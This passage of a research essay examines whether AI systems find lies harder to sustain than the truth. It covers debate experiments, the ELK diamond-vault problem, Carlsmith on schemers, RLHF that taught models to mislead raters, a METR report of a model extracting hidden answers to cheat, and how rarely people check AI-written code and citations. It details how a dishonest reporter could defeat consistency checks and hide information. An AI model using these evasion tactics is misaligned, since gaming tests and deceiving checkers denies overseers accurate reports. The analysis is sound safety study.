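| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. These differences may explain the results, but five pairs are too few to be confident.

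A single critique provided most of the benefit. Removing the rebuttals, which might have forced a liar into contradictions, made no measurable difference. But the researchers hadn't trained these models to lie. The critic could also often point to a concrete error, such as an input on which the program failed, whereas an obfuscated argument has no such error in plain view.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training one model, Alice, to solve competition maths problems while another, Bob, criticised her solutions. An AI judge then decided whether Alice was right, and its verdict determined the reward. When the researchers trained Alice without Bob, the judge gave her more and more reward, but her true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about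 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best from training with the correct answers.

Bob was rewarded for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong, even when she was right. He pointed out real mistakes, but he also wrote in capitals and insisted that her solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In early experiments that didn't limit the length of his criticism, he fooled the judge so often that accuracy collapsed. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Bob only had to make an accusation, and Alice had written her solution before she knew what the accusation would be. Limiting the length of his criticism prevented the collapse, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that the limit may also prevent him from explaining subtle flaws.

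None of these newer experiments let debaters question earlier copies of their opponents, so the practical evidence for that rule still comes from the 2019 debates between people, where the copying was only approximate.

Debate also requires the two systems to compete. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that systems that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before models are likely to collude, and later running occasional full debates to check how the trained models behave.

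## Lies that follow what the checker already believes

Follow-up questions, resampling and debate are all ways to look for contradictions in a false account. But a system may not need to keep an account or remember its earlier lies. Each time someone asks a question, it could work out what the checker would believe from the checker's evidence, and give that as its answer. A person's beliefs about a situation mostly agree with one another and with what the person can see, so answers copied from those beliefs will agree too.

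*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), developed this into the strongest theoretical reply to the argument from consistency. Christiano had helped propose debate three years earlier.

### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The AI considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best. Some of these sequences stop thieves. Others let the diamond be stolen but tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond, and the video looks just as good.

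To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

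Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person would conclude, and reports that. In simple cases the person's conclusion is true, so both reporters give the same answers. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistakes.

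The two reporters give different answers once the tampering is too good for people to notice. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there, that nobody has entered the room and that the camera works. A checker who has only the video can't find a contradiction in the simulator's answers, however many questions they ask. Copies of the simulator would also agree with one another, because they would all make the same calculation.

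The coding agent could do this too, by telling a user who sees only a summary page that all the tests ran and a user who has the log that half of them ran. A stock lie, which is the same for everyone, would fail with the second user, who could check it against the log.

Better training data makes it harder for the human simulator to do well. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people watching the video, and then label the cases truthfully. A reporter that copied the watchers would often be wrong. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could do well by reasoning as carefully as possible with human concepts, since that would uncover any trick a person could devise. It would still miss tampering based on physics no human understands. They raise a similar objection to using AI assistants or debate to teach people more, because the reporter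 could simulate the better-informed people. So they looked for penalties that would make training favor the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers.

### Penalising slow computation

A human simulator has to reason through a person's view of the world to answer even one question, while a direct translator can use what the predictor has already worked out. A penalty on computing time should therefore favour truthful answers, for much the same reason that people expect lying to take more effort.

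Looking up the answer may take longer as the predictor grows, while simulating a person may not. Suppose, for illustration, that simulating a person takes a billion steps per question, and that the direct translator has to read one in every thousand of the predictor's variables, at one step each.

| Variables in the predictor | Steps to translate | Steps to simulate a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |
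| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 10 trillion | 10 billion | 1 billion |

With the smallest predictor, telling the truth takes a thousandth as much computation as lying, but with the largest it takes ten times as much. This reversal depends on the translator having to read a fixed share of the predictor. If a few variables recorded where the diamond was, and the translator could find them easily, telling the truth would take little computation at any predictor size.

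Simulating a person could also take more computation, because some inferences are extremely hard. But hard questions help only if the direct translator can answer them and the human simulator can't. Both might fail to work out what an encrypted message says, for example. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty than about the ones they had considered earlier, and they couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would give the direct translator a large enough speed advantage.

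They also considered penalizing the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, in case the thief's fake screen later rips and reveals the theft.

Their counterexample is a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can therefore say "safe" before it can work out whether that is true.

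### Penalising complexity

Training can also favour reporters that are simple to describe. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only rules connecting human concepts to the predictor's internal state. Developers could train a separate reporter for each question, so an honest one would need very few rules.

But the rules get longer as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. A rule for counting the people in a room is fairly simple if the predictor represents solid objects, longer if it represents molecules, and even longer if it represents atoms or fields. The model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and can't continue indefinitely. They add that translation may already be complicated for existing neural networks, whose inner workings look complex.

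A more precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move. To report where an object is, the direct translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells and compare it with the grid cell by cell. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave. If objects contain enough cells, reporting the truth takes more storage and computing than simulating what the humans believe.

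Another penalty uses the fact that a direct translator depends on the details of one particular predictor, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to testing a Chinese translator by secretly giving them a recording in Klingon. An honest translator won't understand it, while a fraud will "translate" it as fluently as before. However, a dishonest reporter could learn to recognise its own predictor and give nonsense answers when connected to any other. Recognising it takes little extra complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation based on a few physical laws might.

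The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals, received 197 and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* describes one proposal that matches a common hope among machine-learning researchers. Developers would train an honest reporter for a simple predictor, where telling the truth is easy, and then update it in small steps as the predictor improves. At each step, staying honest should require a smaller change than switching to dishonesty. ARC replied that a predictor may develop a new way of representing the world alongside the old one. To stay honest, the reporter would then need a new set of translation rules, and simulating a person could be a smaller change. The reporter might end up honest about things the predictor represents in the old way and dishonest about the rest.

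### Rewarding consistency across many cases

The remedy closest to the argument from consistency is to compare the reporter's answers across many situations. A human simulator generates each answer to be convincing about one video, so its answers about a thousand videos may not form a believable pattern.

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. In general, the vault stops him 1% of the time, and another 1% of the time it tampers with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. But one innocent-looking action, such as reading the same place in the computer's memory over and over, often leads to tampering. When the vault takes this action, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%. People can see the action but don't know that it makes tampering more likely, so they still put the chance at 1%.

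In these cases, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The human simulator explains each safe-looking video as a person would, by concluding that the vault either stopped the robber or tampered with the camera. The two explanations seem equally likely, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if both were true. The direct translator instead reports the predictor's own estimates.

| What the reporter says happened | Human simulator | Direct translator |
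|---|---|---|
| Camera tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Diamond safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | under 1% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two events were unrelated | 6% | 0.5% |

No single answer from the human simulator looks wrong, but across a hundred or so cases its answers almost never report tampering and a safe diamond together, a pattern that shouldn't be there. To avoid such patterns, a dishonest reporter has to account for situations other than the one it is answering about, and it can't predict which ones the checker will compare. There are so many possible combinations that honesty might be the easiest way to pass the checks.

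Christiano and colleagues then describe how a reporter could cheat. It would simulate the person, look for pairs of answers that would produce a suspicious pattern, and alter some of them to cancel it. To know which way to alter them, it has to find out where people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor many times to do that could take more computation than telling the truth. But the reporter could use a model of the world that is only slightly better than the person's. If the person's model has size *N*, the slightly better model might have size 2*N* and the predictor 1 trillion *N*. If computation grows in proportion to size, one run of the predictor would still take 500 million times as much computation as 1,000 runs of the slightly better model.

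A model only twice the size of the person's would miss most of what such a large predictor represents, so the cheat would fail on tampering that the middle model doesn't understand. The cheat could still score better overall than honest answers if the largest errors in people's expectations are also the easiest to correct, or if the computing it saves outweighs the occasional penalty. That is a guess about where people's errors lie, and Christiano and colleagues call their own argument "very far from watertight". They think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the truth a large advantage. But they suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth, and usually more than one story fits the evidence.

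Several contest entries tried another test, based on pairs of situations that look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, while a direct translator gives different ones, so the entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

The Alignment Research Center replied that a dishonest reporter could use that state as a *random seed*, the number that starts a random-number generator. The reporter would use the seed to pick one of the many worlds that fit the video, then answer every question as if that world were real. Its answers would vary from case to case, as the reward requires, but stay consistent within each case because they all describe one world. They could be as detailed as the checker likes. Because the same state always leads to the same world, the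 reporter could repeat its invented details without storing them.

Other entries required the answers to be useful to a second AI, for example by helping it work out the predictor's internal state. Details chosen with a random seed would be little help to an AI that couldn't undo the randomness in a reasonable time. A dishonest reporter could still pass hidden information through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. But if the checker strips out differences in wording and demands consistency, the reporter has to hide the information in which complete, believable world it describes. ARC conceded that there may be no practical way to do this, and awarded prizes to proposals that could be defeated only by assuming that one exists. Demanding consistency therefore makes lying harder even in this worst-case analysis, though nobody proved that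 it makes lying harder than telling the truth.

### When the truth is the dearer answer

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the conditions that make the problem hardest. The predictor's model of the world is far larger than a person's, and each human concept depends on a fixed share of it. The rules for translating between the two models are very complicated, yet the predictor itself has a short description. Simulating a person is easy by comparison, and the system can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Together, these conditions defeat every penalty described so far, though this is less certain for the consistency checks.

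Not every AI that knows more than its checker meets these conditions. The coding agent may know far more about software than its user, but "half the tests ran" means the same thing to both. The agent can read the number from the log and repeat it, but to lie as a human simulator does, it would also have to work out what the user has seen. In ordinary reports like this one, telling the truth is simpler and takes less computation.

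The conditions are more plausible for an AI that learns to predict things in ways nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future, more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second could cost much more. If people asked the first model for an explanation, producing one that would convince a biologist might be easier than translating its own calculations.

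### The extra reasoning that scheming takes

A human simulator doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a system that does have one, a *schemer*, which behaves well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He argues that a schemer has to do reasoning that other systems can skip. It has to work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it needs excuses and cover stories that hold up under investigation.

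Carlsmith also makes the general argument that lies are harder to keep consistent than the truth. His example is a murderer who has to invent what an innocent person can remember. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters most when computing power is scarce, and he credits Christiano with this kind of argument.

Carlsmith tries to estimate how much extra computing a schemer needs. Suppose a network performs fewer than 10,000 calculation steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to behave well takes at least ten of them. The schemer then uses about 0.1% of its computing on this decision. Scheming also lets a system have a simpler goal, which might save space in the network, but Carlsmith guesses that the saving is at most one-millionth of the network's weights, or 0.0001%. He concludes that the burden of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

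He doesn't rely much on the calculation. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion and reuse it. Training may also be too crude to respond to a difference of 0.1%. He says both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with the effects of other choices, such as when the developers stop training. He also notes that deception often succeeds among people, and that an adult playing a bluffing game with children may find deceiving them quite easy. The difficulty of deception therefore depends on how capable the system is compared with its checkers.

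The calculation is also about whether training produces schemers, so it doesn't measure how much work a lie takes. The human simulator avoids most of the extra work that Carlsmith lists, because it doesn't have to remember a goal, wait for an opportunity or decide whether to deceive. But it has to figure out what a person would believe, and whether that takes more work than reporting the truth depends on the conditions in ARC's list.

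Developers could make extra reasoning harder for models by giving them less time or computing power, or by making them plan in writing that people can read. Carlsmith warns that this must not make the models much less useful, and that some versions amount to using weaker models. A time limit would also do little against a human simulator that produces its answer faster than a model could work out the truth. It could even hurt honest answers more than lies, as mental load did in the experiment by Sánchez and colleagues.

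### Speakers who believe the falsehood

A speaker who believes a false account has no lie to keep up. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Self-deception removes the signs of conscious lying and the mental effort that deceiving usually takes.

*Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* (2019) proposes that self-deceivers search their memories as honestly as anyone else, but that the truth is less likely to come to mind by itself. If so, they would not need to make an effort to hold it back.

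In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that von Hippel and Trivers's theory ignores the moral discomfort people feel when they deceive, and doesn't explain why anyone should find self-deceivers credible. They also point to an often-noted gap between what self-deceivers say and what they believe. A person with such a gap still has a conflicting belief that might slip out.

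Carlsmith worries that checking AI models for lies could produce self-deception. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops reacting, they may get a model that has stopped lying, or one that sincerely but wrongly believes it is on their side. He therefore recommends using lie detectors to test models but not to train them. He adds that a self-deceived model counts as a schemer only if some process inside it is still pursuing power and would act when the time came. That process would need accurate information about the model's situation, which researchers could look for in the model's internal activity.

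Believing a falsehood also has a disadvantage that lying doesn't. A coding agent that knows it skipped half the tests can lie about them and still fix the bugs they would have found. If it believes it ran them all, it will look for the bugs in the wrong places. To avoid this, the agent would have to hold the false belief only when someone asked about it, which starts to look like ordinary lying. Sincerity also doesn't change what is in the log, and a sincere agent that rereads the log may correct itself.

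### Worst cases and real checkers

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one possible AI on which it fails, however unlikely that AI is. Their counterexamples therefore show that no penalty they tried guarantees honesty, but not that training usually produces human simulators. The researchers find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn to translate, since the predictor already represents what is going on. In the contest announcement, ARC says that its hard cases "may or may not come up in practice".

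They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone can replace it. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that even this standard misses the main danger. Astral Codex Ten quotes his argument that an AI's abilities might suddenly grow in ways its reporter couldn't interpret, so the reporter would fail when people most needed it.

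A more practical reply is that a human simulator has to know what evidence the checker has. In the diamond example it does, because it has the same video and list of actions as the checker. Astral Codex Ten says that guessing what people expect to hear is easy, because the reporter needs a model of human thinking anyway. But the coding agent can know how people think without knowing whether its user saved a copy of the log, or whether a colleague ran the same tests last night. If it assumes that the user has less evidence than they do, it gives an answer they can prove false.

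A cautious simulator could answer as if to the best-informed checker it might face. It would then tell the truth about anything such a checker could discover, and lie only about the rest. Checkers can use this by hiding some of their evidence from the system and not revealing which reports they will compare with that evidence. The system then has to be honest about more things to avoid being caught.

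ARC considered a similar idea, in which developers hide some of the evidence from the reporter. It replied that a human simulator could allow for its uncertainty and choose the answer most likely to satisfy the checker. ARC accepts that this takes harder reasoning, but says it could still take less computation than telling the truth when simulating people is much simpler than translating. The idea also can't work if the vault has replaced everything the cameras can see with a convincing fake and no other record survives, because the checker then has no evidence to hold back.

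## How often claims are checked, at once or by later events

Hiding some evidence from a system helps only if somebody compares the system's reports with that evidence, so the sceptics' case depends largely on how rarely anyone does so in practice.

### Estimating the rate

Estimating the rate in a real setting requires choosing one kind of claim and deciding what counts as a test of it. A test must be able to give a different result if the claim is false. Rerunning the coding agent's tests or opening its log qualifies, but judging whether its summary sounds professional does not. The remaining steps are to count how many reports get each test and estimate how often each test would expose a lie.

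Suppose users receive 1,000 reports that all the tests ran. They rerun the tests for 50 of them, open the log for another 150 and accept the other 800 without checking, so the checking rate is 20%. If a rerun exposes 95% of false reports and reading the log exposes 40%, the users catch about 11% of the lies.

The two exposure rates are hard to estimate. A company can avoid estimating them by running a trial, with users' consent, in which it plants false reports and counts how many the users reject. If it plants 100 and users reject 11, the true rejection rate is probably between 6% and 19%. If they reject none, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

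Most organisations have only indirect records of how often claims are checked. A chatbot company can log how often users open the sources an answer cites, but this gives only an upper limit on the checking rate, because some users will glance at the page and leave. A list of exposed lies gives only the minimum number of lies told, because an unknown number were never discovered.

### Reviewers facing AI-written code

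Software teams keep unusually good records of their checking. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on or approve before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. The company reached the target after ten months. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI, and review had changed a great deal.

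| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The other human reviewers approved the change without comment, and they may have read it carefully or not at all. The 21% is therefore the better guide to how often a person did more than read the change once, although a comment may only be about style, and a careful reviewer may have no comments.

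The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. On these figures, the number of pull requests that received no human comment roughly quadrupled.

AI-written changes did not get through review more easily than others, either. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-labelled ones were as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. AI lowered the checking rate mainly by increasing the number of changes.

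In open-source AI projects, the share of changes that people reviewed was more stable. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The exceptions were 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, merging at least 300 in a single quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, or about 40% counting only projects that had stayed active throughout.

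By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. This probably means reviewers checked the code less thoroughly, though AI-written code may also contain more routine lines that need no comment.

Other evidence on AI-written code is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review, and an analysis by Zhong and colleagues in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Some people have deliberately stopped reading code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that one firm, StrongDM, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The firm relies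 on automated tests instead.

### Invented citations in court

Looking up a cited case is one of the easiest checks to make, and lawyers have a professional duty to get their citations right. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. The database had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a vendor's blog on legal AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 in late December 2025, so the total tripled in under ten months.

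These figures cover only invented citations that someone caught. The total can rise because lawyers submit more inventions or because courts look up more citations, and both are probably happening. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this*, a judge says that courts could once trust what was in a brief but now have to check whether each precedent is real. Another describes looking up a case number because something in the brief seemed odd. A judge who checks only when something seems odd will catch clumsy inventions more often than plausible ones.

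How easily a falsehood is caught also depends on its kind. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A quick search exposes a nonexistent case, but somebody has to read the judgment to catch a misrepresentation or a false quotation.

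Sometimes the people who are supposed to check claims introduce false ones themselves. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026, an appeals court took the case away from the judge. People sometimes skip a check even when it takes only a few minutes and a career may depend on it.

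### Raters with a few minutes

Low checking rates matter most in training, because a model can learn there which false claims go undetected. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how this training affects the raters.

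The researchers gave raters two tasks. In the first, experienced readers had three minutes to judge which of two answers to a question was right, using the model's argument and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full. In the second, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. For the reading task, the researchers tried two sources of training reward, one that imitated people's judgements on that task and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users.

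| Task and source of the training reward | Raters' overall error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, yet raters approved their answers more often. On the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the higher approval wasn't due to less effort.

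A pilot study had found that raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of the benchmark's tests for each problem, which averaged 34. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. Raters checked often in this experiment, but training made their checks less likely to expose errors because the checks were predictable.

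On the reading task, the untrained model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. In one case it started by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other. The trained model's false arguments were more consistent. Nobody had asked it for consistency, and it had only 7 billion weights, so this seems strong evidence that even a weak system can learn to keep a false account consistent.

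That evidence is now much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The model that assigned the reward was not given the passage at all, and the trained model could only guess and then argue persuasively for its guess.

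They reran the reading experiment with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaining reward by being less truthful. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell did not return. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

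In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that real raters don't have time to check long documents either, so they deliberately withheld the passage to simulate weak supervision. That is a reasonable model of a checker who never opens the source, but it doesn't support their paper's broader claim that standard training practices produce misleading models. The criticisms weaken the programming result less. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

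Later experiments with other setups are consistent with the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test where the model advised shoppers, the training also made unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements more common.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small models only for how far they shifted a listener's belief. One model trained against a stubborn listener went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Training against a stubborn listener also produced fabrication in a larger share of games than training against a neutral one. A checker who is merely hard to convince may therefore get more lies, but looking up the claims should discourage them.

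### What a scorer would credit without checking

Tests of ability also rely on a claim, because a model that submits an answer implies that it solved the task by permitted means. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

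| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

A scorer who checked only whether the final answer passed would report the last figure, about 24 times the first. The model would get credit for more than six weeks of full-time work because nobody had looked for its cheating.

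METR doesn't consider any of the three readings robust. The highest is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably, and leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, because a cheat that METR missed still counts as a success. It could also be too low, because the model might have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks where it was caught cheating.

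METR was reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because developers who notice it would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. A fall in exposed lies is therefore as hard to interpret as the rise in the court database.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can test a claim even if nobody thought of the right question at the time, and the speaker can't control the result. A claim that code works may be tested within minutes, if a user reruns the tests, or months later, if a customer who has never heard of the claim hits a bug.

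He and colleagues looked for such traces as human review declined. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

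In research, a later check can take years. Chandna and colleagues discovered the cut passages only because they wanted to build on the experiment. Each rerun with full passages needed about eight high-end graphics processors for three days, and they had the resources to rework only one of the three setups. A reader on the forum pointed out that other papers had meanwhile cited the result as a natural example of misalignment. Nobody suggests that Wen and colleagues lied, but if an honest mistake in a prominent paper with public code can go unnoticed this long, a false claim that its author was trying to protect could go unnoticed for longer.

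A false claim may also be exposed too late to influence the speaker. In training, a grader usually scores an answer soon after the model writes it. If the answer turns out to be false a year later, the reward has already shaped the model. A human forecaster who was wrong can lose clients and remember why. A model that makes a two-year forecast will probably have been replaced before anyone knows the result, and its successor learns from the mistake only if someone turns the outcome into training data.

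If developers penalise every claim that events disprove, a model can avoid penalties by being right or by making claims that events can't disprove. For example, "Performance may vary under heavy load" is harder to disprove than "the program handles 5,000 users". A forecast can leave out the date or depend on a condition that is unlikely to be met. The model doesn't have to plan any of this. Later events deter lies only if the checker requires claims specific enough to be disproved and penalises evasive answers when they are given.

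Developers can shorten the wait by training models on past questions with known outcomes. But the outcome may already be in a model's training data, in which case the model is reproducing it rather than predicting it.

### Finding contradictions before the outcome

Forecasts can sometimes be checked before the outcome is known, because forecasts about related events must be consistent with one another. If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and everyone else combined a 60% chance, at least one forecast is wrong whoever wins. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned ten such rules into automatic tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). One rule is that the chance of two events both happening must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

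They measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could lock in by betting against the forecasts, whatever happened. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts *p* and *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The profit is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and the researchers used that value as the threshold for failing a test. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is more than five times as large because a small difference in probability near certainty is a big difference in odds.

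Across models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with *Brier scores*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The correlation between contradictions and Brier scores was above 0.9 for some tests, including the one on conditional probabilities, but other tests were little help in predicting accuracy. The researchers also published 3,000 tests on forecasts that resolve in 2028, so that anyone can measure consistency years before the outcomes are known.

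This gives the argument from consistency only limited support. These models were aiming for accuracy, and a confused forecaster will tend to be both inconsistent and inaccurate. A deceptive forecaster could start from a coherent false picture and derive every probability from it. It would pass all ten tests, much as a dishonest reporter that picks one believable world passes every question about a single video.

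The researchers also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions by answering related questions and adjusting the answers. It became more consistent on the tests it had corrected for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. A checker should therefore reserve some kinds of test that the forecaster hasn't used to correct itself.

### Cheaper checkers

AI systems could raise these low rates by doing the checking. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review reached 84% of pull requests within months, far more than the human reviewers could have managed. An AI checker can look up every citation in a brief, and Charlotin has built a tool that does so. Paleka and colleagues tested most of their AI forecasters on 5,000 groups of related questions, which no human panel would have answered, but they gave o1-preview only 50 groups for each of the ten tests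 because of its price.

Coverage is easy to measure, but there are far fewer good figures on how many lies these checkers catch. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. Catch rates can be high when the question is simple and public. Paleka and colleagues used an AI search service to establish how news events had turned out, and found errors in fewer than 5% of cases.

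One forum reader asked Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, to look for bugs in the original code. It found the truncated passages and a few other possible faults, which the reader hadn't verified. The reader already knew there was a bug to find, so this is weak evidence of how often such a search would succeed without that knowledge. But asking a model to inspect the code of every new paper would take far less effort than the original investigation.

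AI checkers can also fail on lies unlike those their designers tested, as the 50 unrelated questions did. Wen and colleagues had the same problem with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had ranked bad programs as more suspicious than good ones 99.3% of the time on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Wen and colleagues' improved version did little better than guessing on the models they had trained with human feedback. An AI reviewer that approves 84% of changes and fails in this way would raise the checking rate but barely change the number of exposed lies.

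### Rare checks and large penalties

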